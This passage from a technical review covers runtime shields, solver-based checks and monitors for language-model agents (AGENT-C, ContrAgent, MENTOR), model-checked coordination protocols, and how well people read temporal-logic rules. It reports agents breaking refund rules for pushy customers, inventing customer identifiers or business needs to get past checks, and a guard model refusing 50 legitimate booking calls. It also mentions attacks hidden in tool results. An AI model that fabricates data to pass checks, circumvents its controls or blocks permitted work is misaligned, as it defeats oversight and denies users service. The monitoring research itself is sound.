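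Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. It can come before the executor's decision and give it a list of safe moves to choose from, or come after the decision and replace the move if it is unsafe. Replacing moves afterwards works even if nobody can inspect or change the executor, but the substitute may not help. For example, a contaminated robot that proposes entering the airlock could be made to wait, propose the airlock again, and be made to wait again.

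A shield interferes minimally if it changes a move only when that move would leave the safe states. The table above has this property. For example, it lets a contaminated robot go back into the waste room because that move, though pointless, breaks no rule. Without a requirement like this, a shield could succeed completely by keeping the robot in the pharmacy all day. Bloem and colleagues' 2015 shields must also return control quickly. After an error, they may deviate from the system's outputs for at most k consecutive steps, provided that no further error occurs in the meantime.

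If the approved plan has already passed a full check against the same rules and model that the shield uses, all its states are safe, so a minimally interfering shield intervenes only when the executor departs from the plan. Even then, the shield enforces only the rules, so it would still allow the noisy detour past sleeping patients, which breaks none of them.

### Safe forever and never finished

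Suppose the washing station breaks down while the robot is contaminated. The robot can wait in the corridor indefinitely, and the shield will allow every step, because no finite run violates "the medicine eventually arrives". Blocking alone therefore can't enforce liveness. It can even prevent progress, because a repaired plan that depends on a blocked move stops there and the shield doesn't supply another plan.

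Adding a deadline turns a delivery requirement into a safety property, such as "the medicine arrives within thirty minutes." A shield can enforce this by blocking any move after which on-time delivery is no longer guaranteed. However, tracking the deadline requires adding a clock to the game, which multiplies the number of states. And if staff can hold the ward door shut for half an hour, no starting state is safe and no shield exists.

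That last case also shows that the shield depends on an accurate model of the environment. If the model assumed that the corridor door never locks, (airlock, contaminated) would stay in the safe set, and the shield would let the robot enter that state and risk being trapped. But a model that allows for every conceivable mishap may leave the robot with almost no permitted actions.

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, from 2025, deals with shields whose assumptions about the environment turn out to be false. Its shield is built from a GR(1) specification, so it covers goals as well as safety rules. When the software detects that the environment has broken an assumption, it repairs the specification using inductive logic programming, which infers logical rules from examples, and weakens the goals only when necessary. In tests on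 a mine-pump controller and the Atari game Seaquest, learning agents with the adaptive shield obeyed their specifications throughout and earned close to the best possible reward.

An approver would want to know if a goal had been weakened, even if the new shield works perfectly. The same is true for any executor that edits its own rules.

### Checking tool calls as a language model writes them

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. Because the arguments can be any text or number, the number of possible calls is unlimited, and a table like the hospital's cannot cover them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AGENT-C, which instead runs a new logical query before every call.

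A developer writes rules with five building blocks: Before, After, Seq, Forall and Exists. In one example, a shop's agent must confirm a customer's identity before it looks at an order. The rule requires an earlier identity check whose result matches the owner of that particular order. AGENT-C translates it into first-order logic, roughly as

∀t [ lookup at t → ∃t′ < t ( identity check at t′ ∧ result(t′) = owner of the order ) ].

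First-order logic can compare the result of one call with the argument of another. To do this, ordinary LTL would need separate propositions for every customer and order. The rules can also refer to facts in the shop's database, which AGENT-C reads through small functions that the tool's developers supply. AGENT-C assumes that no other process changes the data in the meantime.

When the model proposes a call, AGENT-C adds it to the record of earlier calls and passes the record and the rules to Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. If the solver finds some way to continue the session that satisfies every rule, the call goes ahead. Requiring every continuation to comply, an option Kamath and colleagues considered, would be too strict because an agent could always break a rule later.

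This gives AGENT-C some lookahead. Suppose the agent must eventually close any file it opens and must never close the audit log. Opening the audit log doesn't immediately break either rule, so a monitor without lookahead would allow it. The solver rejects the call because no continuation can satisfy both rules.

But the solver only checks that one compliant continuation exists, even if that continuation depends on the environment cooperating. In the hospital, this test would let the contaminated robot into the airlock because the corridor door might stay open, whereas a shield built from a game would keep the robot out.

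If the solver rejects a call, the model has to produce another. With an open-weight model, AGENT-C controls text generation, so it can go back to the start of the call and generate a different one. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so AGENT-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again. After a set number of failures, it records an error message that the model receives before its next attempt. The solver has two minutes per query, and only a positive answer lets a call through, so a timeout counts as a rejection. The solver also reuses work from earlier queries in the session, which is a small case of incremental re-verification.

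With the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, going back within a call raised success on retail tasks from 36.5 to 42.1 percent compared with prompting again. It also cut the number of tokens the model wrote by 40 percent on retail tasks and 54 percent on airline tasks.

Kamath and colleagues prove that a record that complies with the rules still complies after any call AGENT-C returns. A record complies if it can still be continued in a way that meets every rule, so some duties may still be open. AGENT-C therefore also checks the end of the session. A session that ends normally has met every rule. If the agent tries to stop while a duty is open, the session ends with an error, and the theorem no longer applies to it.

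### Results on two 2025 models

The tests used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which a language model plays a customer who contacts a shop or an airline. Kamath and colleagues added 17 retail tasks and 17 airline tasks in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids.

Across all of these, AGENT-C raised conformance from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. Task success rose as well, from 71.8 to 75.2 percent and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. Both models date from 2025, so the figures for unguarded agents may not describe current ones. On tasks with ordinary customers, the results were:

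| Model and tasks | Conformance without AGENT-C | Success without AGENT-C | Success with AGENT-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The hostile customers account for much of the gap in the headline numbers. Without AGENT-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in only 4 of the 17 hostile retail tasks, and the customer got what they wanted in 5 of the 17. One customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account, and the model tried to issue it even though its instructions prohibited doing so. With AGENT-C, the model refused and passed the case to a human.

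Stricter enforcement raised the success rate partly because a task counts as a success only if the agent also followed the rules. An unguarded agent that finished a task by breaking a rule got no credit, so blocking the violation with AGENT-C was unlikely to lower the success rate. To succeed, the agent still had to find a legitimate way to finish, and it sometimes did. On the airline tasks, it failed more than half the time with or without AGENT-C.

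The extra work takes time. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with AGENT-C and 333 seconds without it.

### What 100 percent conformance covers

Conformance in AGENT-C means following the encoded rules, which can differ from the approved policy. The shop's policy, for example, allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formula accepts the original payment method or any payment method whose identifier contains the text "gift_card". A refund to someone else's gift card would therefore satisfy the formula, although Kamath and colleagues call it a faithful translation. Unless another rule or the refund tool blocked the refund, the agent would send the money and still be scored as fully conformant.

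Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote a second version of the rules from the English policy. With Qwen3-8B on the retail tasks, this version gave exactly the same conformance and success rates as the handwritten rules. That is encouraging for people who can't write logic, but the comparison covers only one agent and one policy, and it wouldn't reveal a mistake that both versions share.

A conformance score also depends heavily on which rules are encoded. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) checked recorded customer-service sessions against 37 policy rules. Claude 3.7, an older model, reached the right outcome in many of the sessions. But in 97 to 99 percent of those successful sessions, it wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same turn at least once, which the policies forbid, though few customers would have noticed. With that rule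 counted, the model completed no task properly in all four attempts. Without it, the model did so for 19 to 59 percent of tasks, depending on the domain.

### Separating the agent's faults from its tools' faults

Xiao and colleagues' own system, ContrAgent, appeared in September 2026. Like Mallozzi and colleagues' tool, it uses contracts, each with an assumption and a guarantee. For example, a contract might assume that the policy service supplies valid authorization data, and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. ContrAgent reports whether the assumption or the guarantee failed, so an operator can tell a broken service from a misbehaving agent.

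ContrAgent can also withhold a tool's result from the agent if the result breaks the contract's assumption, but it can't undo anything the tool has already done.

After each call, ContrAgent rewrites the contract's formula into whatever remains to be satisfied. For instance, once an approval has arrived, "no refund before approval" reduces to "true" and needs no further checking. The time per check therefore doesn't grow with the length of the session, but this method limits lookahead. ContrAgent reports a violation when the remaining formula simplifies to "false", and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen after the violation has become unavoidable. If the agent opened the audit log, the remaining formula would be "eventually close it, and never close it". A simplifier that handles the two parts separately might not detect the contradiction.

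They tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash on standard operating procedures from seven domains, including banks, hotels and libraries. In the table, success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that it correctly left undone:

| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | none |
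| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The prompted agent completed 87 percent of permitted tasks when procedures had one or two constraints, but 18 percent when they had ten or more, because it refused too much. With a weaker model, its safety fell from 94 to 45 percent. With ContrAgent, safety stayed at 98 percent on the weaker model, as one would expect of a check that reads only the calls. Success fell to 68 percent, since the agent still has to do the task itself.

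The check covers only those calls. Among recorded attacks that hid instructions in tool results, 82 percent of the successful ones that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious call. Some only distracted the agent, and others caused harm through its written reply.

In the healthcare domain, ContrAgent lowered the success rate from 90 to 83 percent. The agent received a message explaining why its call had been rejected and could have tried something else, but didn't.

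### Agents that get stuck

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues consider this kind of failure the most important empirical finding about enforcement. In one τ-bench study, a guard blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the guard kept them from a customer's record, the agents invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check, and when it blocked those, they invented more. Dantas and colleagues adopt the study's term for this loss, the "verifier tax".

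The evidence is limited because the study used only two open-weight models and nobody has replicated it. Dantas and colleagues give it their lowest certainty rating, which means further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. They give the same rating to the claim that runtime enforcement achieves 100 percent conformance, which is based on AGENT-C and one other system. Seven of the nine main claims they assessed have this rating.

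AGENT-C's success rate rose on the same benchmark, plausibly because AGENT-C makes the model look for a compliant call instead of just refusing the noncompliant one. But the two studies also used different models and rules, so their results don't establish that this caused the difference.

One way to avoid the drawback of blocking is to warn instead. The survey describes ProbGuard, which learns a probabilistic model from recorded runs and raises an alarm when a violation becomes likely. In driving tests, it warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead, with no false alarms. With household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent, and the agents still completed 80 percent of their tasks. The executor can carry on after a warning, so this method offers less protection than a shield and is useful only if someone is there to respond.

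### A shield that suggests the next step

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agents under several guards and provides better evidence about stalling. One guard, a language model that judges each call, blocked 50 calls in a row from an agent trying to book a flight, on the grounds that the agent needed the user's confirmation. The manual didn't require confirmation for that task. In another test, a guard with fixed rules correctly stopped a request for a business-class seat in 13 of 20 runs. Its responses never mentioned that economy class was allowed, and in 5 of the runs the agent booked nothing.

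MENTOR, from October 2026, builds its shield from a game, as in the hospital example, and also marks which calls make progress. In each state of the game, a call is unsafe if it breaks a rule at once or makes a later violation unavoidable, and progressing if it brings an open duty closer to completion. For example, a travel manual might require a distance check before any booking and forbid flights under 500 kilometres. The agent chooses the calls, and the environment determines the results, including the distance. At the start, both booking calls are unsafe and the distance check is progressing. If the distance is 700 kilometres, booking a flight becomes progressing. Ending the session is also a call, and it remains unsafe until the agent has made the booking.

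The game covers the order of calls, and a solver handles their arguments. If the agent asks for business class without a valid reason, the solver finds acceptable values, and MENTOR suggests the same booking in economy. Unguarded agents often responded to a refusal by inventing an urgent business need. MENTOR accepts such a reason only if it was in the user's original request.

MENTOR can act in either of the two positions that Alshiekh and colleagues described. The simpler version blocks or allows each finished tool call and returns advice as text. The other version works while the model is writing, setting the probability of unsafe tool names to zero and raising the probability of those that make progress, by more each time the agent ignores them. It must still check the finished call, because two arguments can each be acceptable but unsafe together.

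Anand and colleagues used a demanding measure, the chance that an agent completes a task in compliance with the manual five times out of five. With text advice, MENTOR raised it for both of the commercial models they tested:

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | Claude Haiku 4.5 with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
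| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The small open-weight model Gemma 4 scored 51 percent on the operations tasks without a guard and 72 percent with MENTOR's advice. With the three other guards it scored between 28 and 62 percent, so at least one of them lowered its score. The weakest agent, Llama 3.1, often failed to follow written advice in these four domains and did better when MENTOR changed the probabilities directly.

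The game-based guarantee doesn't cover two steps that language models perform first. One group of models translates the manual into logic and revises the result until it agrees with test cases that the models also wrote. Anand and colleagues say this doesn't prove the translation correct, and weaker models produced noticeably worse shields. During each session, another model reads the user's request and any tool results in ordinary language and turns them into facts the game can use. If it records a 400-kilometre trip as 700 kilometres, the shield will be in the wrong state and recommend the forbidden flight.

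Dantas and colleagues list verified replanning as an open problem, meaning that no system they reviewed could respond to a violation with a new sequence of steps that satisfies the rules. AGENT-C came closest, by replacing one call. MENTOR also suggests one call at a time, but it takes the rest of the task into account when choosing the call.

MENTOR gets around the limits of blocking by preventing the agent from stopping while a duty is unmet. An unmet duty becomes a violation when the session ends, so the shield can block the call that would end it. But if the booking system is down, the agent can neither book the trip nor end the session. In these four domains, Anand and colleagues therefore limited each agent to 40 calls and had MENTOR stop intervening after 25, whether or not the trip was booked.

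## Agent coordination protocols repaired from model-checker counterexamples

Each shield in the previous section monitors a single agent. Agents that share tools and exchange messages can all follow their own rules and still deadlock, with each waiting for another. The standard example is the dining philosophers, who sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours and need two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left and hold on to it, nobody can eat. *DPBench* (2026) gave this problem to groups of five language-model agents that acted simultaneously and couldn't communicate. The groups deadlocked in 25 to 90 percent of runs, depending on the model.

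In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a protocol for the agents before they start work. A model checker then searches for runs in which the protocol fails. If it finds one, the language model uses the counterexample to repair the protocol, much as INPROVF does with robot skills, and the checker verifies the repaired protocol from scratch.

### Topology and programs

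The language model begins with a topology, which lists the agents, the resources they share and the channels between them. Most of the resources are locks, which only one agent can hold at a time. Each channel carries only certain types of message, in order and in one direction.

The model then writes a program for each agent in PlusCal, a notation that resembles ordinary code. Software translates the programs into TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent systems. The programs cover only coordination, meaning when an agent takes or releases a lock and when it sends or waits for a message. Where an agent must use its judgement, for example about whether a draft is good enough, the program has an "either/or" and the checker tries both branches, so the check doesn't depend on predicting the agent's decision.

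TLC, the model checker for TLA+, explores every order in which the agents could act and every choice they could make. It tests four main properties:

- Two agents never hold the same lock at once.
- The agents never deadlock.
- No lock is still held when the agents have finished.
- No channel still contains a message when the agents have finished.

Repairs can change the programs but not the topology.

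### Two repairs to a survey-writing team

In one of the hardest tasks, seven agents write a survey paper. Four researchers each cover a subtopic, a data analyst makes the figures, a reviewer comments on the sections and an editor-in-chief assembles the paper. They share six locks and 17 channels.

In the first version of the protocol, the data analyst deals with one request from each researcher and then finishes. TLC found a 97-step run that ends in deadlock:

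1. The data analyst finishes after the initial requests.
2. Researcher D, whom the reviewer has told to revise, sends the analyst a new request and waits for figures.
3. The reviewer waits for researcher D's revised section.
4. The editor waits for the reviewer's final approval.

The language model rewrote the analyst's program to accept requests from any researcher in any order. The program now keeps a flag for each researcher instead of counting requests, and it finishes only when every flag is set. The reviewer's program had a similar fault because it counted approvals, so a second repair gave it flags too. TLC then explored all 7.7 million states of the protocol in 45 seconds and found no violation.

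TraceFix's loop stops as soon as TLC finds no violation, so a much worse repair would also have passed. If the language model had deleted the reviewer's option to ask for revisions, no researcher would have needed more figures and this deadlock would have disappeared. A protocol in which all seven agents finish immediately would pass vacuously. *ModelWisdom* (2026), a tool with a similar repair loop, has a mode that lets the user review each fix before accepting it.

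### Which protocols needed repair

Xia and colleagues tested the method on 48 tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the designer. Thirty protocols (62.5 percent) passed at the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Protocols passed at the first attempt on 14 of the 16 easy tasks, but on only 4 of the 16 hard ones.

Deadlocks prompted 20 of the 29 repair attempts. In seven of these, an agent committed to waiting for one message before checking which message had arrived. In another six, a central agent finished too early, as in the survey task. Of the other nine attempts, five followed checks that timed out, three followed syntax errors, and one followed an unread message.

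All nine tasks that used only locks passed on the first attempt, including the dining philosophers problem with seven philosophers. The language model had the agents take their forks in a fixed order, a textbook solution. *DPBench* found that groups of agents handle this problem badly when they improvise. A language model may still be able to write a protocol for it, although *DPBench* tested different models.

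### When a full recheck is good enough

TLC rechecks the entire protocol after each repair, which takes little time for these tasks. Checking the final protocol took under 60 seconds for every task and typically less than one second. The whole design process averaged 594 seconds, most of it spent on the language model's work, so even an instantaneous incremental checker would have made little difference to the total time.

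This kind of repair may also have little to reuse from the earlier check, because a check that stops at a counterexample leaves part of the protocol unexplored. An approved plan, by contrast, has already passed a complete check.

Full checking becomes slow as teams grow. In the tasks where developers share code modules, there are 525 states with three agents, 33,000 with five and 2.1 million with seven, or roughly 8ⁿ for n agents. Eleven agents would give about 8.6 billion states, which would take between 14 hours and three days to explore at the speeds of TLC's three slowest checks. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), a survey of how researchers verify consensus protocols, reports a check with four monitors that covered 206 million states in about 11 minutes, with exponential growth beyond that.

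After the five timeouts, the language model lowered the limit on queued messages or simplified how agents retry failed steps so that the checks could finish. The agents kept the full retry behaviour when they ran, so TLC had verified a simpler protocol than the one they used. Xia and colleagues call this "semantic drift". A faster check might have made the simplification unnecessary, but an incremental check would first have needed a finished one to build on.

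Checking one agent at a time would also save work, as Johnson and colleagues do with servers and databases. However, Dantas and colleagues found no study with a general method of this kind for teams of language-model agents. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, compares a modified agent with the original, which takes little computation because it involves only that agent's own states. The comparison ignores any steps the modified agent has added and requires the rest of each run to be something the original could have done.

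Checking that a modified agent does nothing the original couldn't do is useful for a single agent but can miss a deadlock in a team. Suppose the original data analyst, after its first reply to a researcher, accepts either another request or a message that the researcher is done. A modified analyst that accepts only the message that the researcher is done passes the check, but a researcher who has to revise will wait forever for new figures.

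A small edit to a protocol can also cause a violation that appears only after many steps. *PaxosLease Revisited* (Trencséni, 2026) studies a protocol that gives one computer at a time control of a resource for a limited period. One rule treats a computer that has crashed and restarted as a new owner. If the rule instead treats it as the same owner, two computers can control the resource at once. TLC found this violation in a 43-state run in which two machines crash and restart and two old messages arrive late.

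TraceFix makes all its repairs before the agents start. A repair halfway through a run would start with some locks already taken and some messages in transit, so a check from the normal starting state might not cover it. The other agents would also have to wait, and forty-five seconds, though short compared with the design process, is about half the length of an average run.

### What TLC didn't check

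A protocol that passes can still fail in ways that the four properties don't cover.

- **Liveness.** The reviewer could reject a section forever. Xia and colleagues leave this out on purpose, because a reviewer may have good reasons to keep rejecting a draft, and a rule that every run must end would exclude valid protocols.
- **Longer queues.** The default limit is three messages per channel. TLC reports a violation if any run would exceed the limit, so in a protocol that passes, a fourth message never has to wait as long as the agents follow their programs. If an agent sends extra messages, the team can reach a state that TLC never examined.
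- **Other team sizes.** A result for four researchers doesn't carry over to five.
- **The quality of the work.** The survey could be wrong from beginning to end.

Xia and colleagues repeated the check on five tasks with limits of three, five and seven messages. Four passed every time, and the fifth timed out at all three limits. The passes at higher limits add little evidence, because a protocol that never exceeds three messages has the same reachable states whether the limit is three or seven. *Event-B Agent* (2026) adds proofs to address the shortcomings of bounded checking. A language model first repairs a formal model from counterexamples and then works on proving it correct.

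### Four ways of running the agents

Once a protocol passes, software copies each agent's program into its prompt. Xia and colleagues compared four arrangements:

- Topology-monitored: a monitor rejects any operation that uses a channel, lock or message type outside the topology.
- Prompt-only: the agents have the same tools and protocol-based prompts, but nothing checks their operations against the topology.
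- Mediator-enforced: a mediator handles all locks and messages on the agents' behalf.
- Chat-only: the agents talk in a shared chat room, without locks, channels or a protocol.

The experiment covered all 48 tasks in each arrangement, with two models and three levels of injected faults. Each combination was run three times, for a total of 3,456 runs. The table gives the results for gpt-5-mini, with 432 runs per arrangement. The last column includes livelock, in which agents keep acting but make no progress.

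| Arrangement | Average share of objectives met | Runs meeting every objective | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology-monitored | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Prompt-only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediator-enforced | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Chat-only | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The prompt-only agents also had instructions based on the protocol, so the drop from 21.1 to 8.8 percent measures the benefit of the monitor, not of verification. The mediator had the lowest rate of deadlock and livelock but often left work unfinished, because it couldn't adapt when one of the agents' ordinary tools failed.

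With the weaker gpt-5-nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 percentage points in the monitored and mediated arrangements and by 30 to 36 points in the other two. The monitor also rejected more operations, 2,350 compared with 1,354 for gpt-5-mini.

### Verified and unverified protocols compared

To measure the benefit of verification itself, Xia and colleagues ran two protocols on each of 15 tasks, one that had failed TLC's check and one that had passed, for a total of 270 runs under the topology monitor. Verification cut the rate of deadlock and livelock from 31.1 to 14.1 percent, or from 42 to 19 runs out of 135 if the runs were evenly divided between the two groups. The average share of objectives met rose from 72.6 to 82.1 percent. The difference was largest when the researchers injected faults. Results were mixed on tasks where the original problem had been a timeout,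 which fits with the drift that simplification causes.

One of the 15 tasks shows why a few test runs are a poor substitute for a model checker. The unverified protocol let a developer hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and let the agent that runs the tests hold the build server while waiting for the repository. TLC proved that this could deadlock, but none of the nine runs did. Both protocols met every objective without injected faults. With two faults, the verified protocol still met them all, while the unverified one met only 70.8 percent.

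The 8.8 percent and 14.1 percent figures both describe verified protocols under the same monitor, but on different tasks. The 8.8 percent comes from the main comparison, which covers all 48 tasks, including many easy ones. The 14.1 percent comes from the paired test, which could only use tasks with a protocol that had failed the check. Its 15 tasks therefore probably come from the 18 that needed repair, 12 of which were hard. The 14.1 percent figure is probably the better guide for judging whether to trust a repaired protocol.

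### Why verified protocols still fail

TLC's result applies to agents that follow their programs exactly. The real agents receive those programs as text in a prompt and can deviate from them. The monitor catches an agent that uses the wrong channel or lock, but not one that uses the right ones in the wrong order.

For example, the data analyst might overlook its flags and finish after the fourth request, as in the first version of the protocol. The monitor checks only the operations that agents attempt, so it would have nothing to reject, and the original deadlock could happen again.

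Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.8 percent to departures from the step order. Those departures may not explain the whole figure, since it includes livelocks, which TLC didn't check for. Agents could reach some of these livelocks while following a verified protocol exactly.

Language models seem to be particularly weak at keeping steps in order. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, tested seven models on procedures that required 2 to 50 tool calls. Every model did worst on the rules about overall sequence, passing 11 to 69 percent of those checks, compared with 65 to 100 percent of the checks on choosing the right branch. The tests used single agents with artificial arithmetic tools, so the exact rates may not apply to teams of agents doing real work.

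### Tracking each agent's position

As a fix, Xia and colleagues propose giving the monitor a program counter for each agent to record the step it has reached. Before each operation, the monitor would look up what the program allows next, reject anything else and then advance the counter. At an "either/or", it would allow any of the listed options. If the monitor also checked the counter before letting an agent finish, the data analyst couldn't leave early. The counter would do the same job as the automaton's state in the hospital example. Xia and colleagues haven't built this yet and call it their most immediate open direction.

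Studies of single agents suggest that enforcing the protocol at run time would keep agents closer to it but could create new ways to get stuck. Sikaroudi's library tracks an agent's position in the protocol and offers only the tools allowed at that point. In tests with simulated airline customers who tried to avoid confirming changes, ordinary agents made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs with one model and 13 of 50 with another. The restricted agents made none, but the design guarantees this result because the same check for a "yes" both unlocks the tools and determines the score. With the first model, only the ordinary agent succeeded in 13 runs. In 11 of those, the restricted agent had given up and transferred the customer to a human. In a team, an agent that gave up like this could leave others waiting for its next message.

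In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) go further and show the agent only its current step. The share of runs in which agents used at least half the expected tools rose from 76–95 percent to 95–99 percent, depending on the model. But the three larger models gave slightly fewer correct answers, and results on some branching procedures were much worse, which Schabert and Peters attribute to the agents' inability to look ahead. A program counter wouldn't have this drawback if the agents could still read their whole program.

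The monitor's response to a wrong step also matters. In Elkoussy and Perez's tests, compliance improved for five of the seven models when the monitor blocked a call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it. A stricter version that ended the run after repeated violations was the worst setting for four of them. Neither response would suit a team very well, because letting the repeated call through could bring back the deadlock, and stopping an agent that holds a lock could block every agent that needs it.

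Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, avoid the problem by using code instead of a language model to control the order of steps. A person or a planning model writes one workflow for the whole team, and software derives a program for each agent. The programs call a language model only for individual actions, such as reviewing a draft. At every branch and loop, one agent decides what happens next, and its program sends the decision to the agents that need it. In the survey task, the reviewer's program would send the data analyst's program a message indicating whether another round of revisions was coming, so the analyst wouldn't finish too soon.

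Bollig and colleagues prove that the derived programs never deadlock, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. After a repair to the workflow, the software can derive the programs again, and the theorem applies to the new versions without model checking. The language has no built-in locks, though, so a team that shares a laboratory instrument or a build server would have to coordinate access through messages.

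## Whether people understand the formal rules they approve

Every check described so far relies on rules that someone has accepted as correct. If such a check replaces human review of each repair, the reviewer approves only the rules, usually before anything has gone wrong, and never sees the repairs. This protects patients only if the reviewer can tell a sound set of rules from a faulty one.

### Judging rules for a game of capture the flag

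In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether 62 people, most of them new to formal methods, could understand rules written in signal temporal logic (STL). STL adds time limits and numerical measurements to operators such as "always" and "eventually". For example, G[0,30](battery ≥ 20) means that the battery stays at 20 percent or more for the first 30 minutes.

Each participant saw a grid with a blue team, a flag and sometimes a red team that never moved. They also saw rules for the blue team's movements. The blue team won if it brought the flag home without running into a red player. For each of 30 cases, participants chose one of three answers: every plan that obeys the rules wins, some plan that obeys them loses, or no plan can obey them.

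An approver similarly has to judge whether the rules permit only acceptable plans, because the executor could choose any plan they permit as the repair.

Mean accuracy was 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half the cases in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent. Participants leaned toward that answer. They were usually right about valid rules, but wrong more often than right when the rules allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan.

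Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with higher scores (0.28). The 13 participants who knew the field best were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. Translating the formulas into indented English or a decision tree did not significantly change accuracy, although participants preferred the English.

The participants were also new to the game and had little at stake, whereas a ward manager would know the ward well. But the rules had only 17 to 49 symbols and the opponents stood still, so the task was easier than most real ones.

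Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve these results by making people work through examples. Their 55 participants chose only between "valid" and "invalid". Two of the three groups had to draw routes that obeyed the rules before they answered, either three winning routes for "valid" or one losing route for "invalid". Drawing roughly doubled the time people spent, but scores didn't differ significantly between the groups. All three averaged between 62 and 67 percent, and guessing would have scored 50. This time, accuracy on valid and invalid rules didn't differ significantly.

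In one group, nobody checked the routes, and about a third of the routes broke the rules. When the rules were faulty, people who correctly answered "invalid" were less likely to have drawn a permitted route than people who wrongly answered "valid". Some people therefore seem to have reached the right answer by relying on a losing route that the rules forbade.

### A dose that the robot must give exactly once

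Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, looked for the misunderstandings behind such errors. They surveyed students who had taken lectures on LTL and 29 researchers who had used it. The researchers made mistakes in 15 percent of their translations from LTL into English and 28 percent of those from English into LTL. The students made mistakes in about 23 and 47 percent, respectively.

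One question asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one state. A hospital might need the same formula for a robot that must give a patient exactly one dose. A common wrong answer has the form

F(dose ∧ X G ¬dose).

People who write this seem to read it as "go to the first dose, and after that there are no more". But F can pick out any moment in the run, so the formula requires only that some dose is the last one:

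| Run | What the hospital wants | What the formula allows |
|---|---|---|
| No dose | not allowed | not allowed |
| One dose at 9:00 | allowed | allowed |
| Doses at 9:00 and 9:05 | not allowed | allowed |

A correct version is ¬dose U (dose ∧ X G ¬dose), which rules out any dose before the last one. The mistake appeared in four of the researchers' answers and in those of 15 students.

An approved plan with one dose satisfies both formulas, so the mistake could go unnoticed for years. If the robot then loses its record of a delivery, its repaired plan could give the dose again and still pass the check.

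Greenman and colleagues found several other recurring mistakes:

- People leave out "always". Without its G, the washing rule becomes waste → (¬ward W wash), which applies only to the first state. The robot starts in the pharmacy, so it can then go anywhere.
- People treat "until" as "weak until". They would see no difference between the washing rule with W and the same rule with U. Half of one class of 57 students misread U this way.
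- People think p U q requires p to become false when q becomes true.
- People apply a condition one step too early or too late.

Practice may reduce these errors. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes teaching software that adapts to each learner's misconceptions. But a hospital would probably prefer not to teach its ward managers logic.

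### Letting a language model write the formula

In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026), the user describes a task in English. A language model translates the description into LTL, and fixed grammatical rules turn the formula back into English for the user to confirm. Because the second translation starts from the formula, it can expose the language model's mistakes.

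However, the user still has to understand the result. In English, the faulty dose formula would read something like "eventually, a dose is given and from the next state on, it always holds that no dose is given". Many readers would take this to mean one dose. Siu and colleagues' results give little reason to expect English wording alone to prevent such misreadings.

Bayat and colleagues measured how often the first translation goes wrong, using 5,900 pairs of randomly generated formulas and English descriptions. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the five models they tested, translated 69 percent correctly when its prompt included examples. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Many of these formulas were more convoluted than a typical hospital rule, but even on an older benchmark with smaller formulas, the best score was 76 percent. Newer models may do better.

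Some of the failures came from English descriptions that didn't clearly express the intended meaning. The researchers reviewed the descriptions that every model had mistranslated and rewrote 29 percent of all the paraphrases in the benchmark, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points.

The benchmark uses placeholders such as "prop1", so it doesn't test whether a model connects words to the right facts about the world. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested older models on this and reports that their main failure was writing valid formulas with wrong or invented propositions. Software can easily reject an invented proposition, but it can't detect that a rule about the ward's door should have been about the ward.

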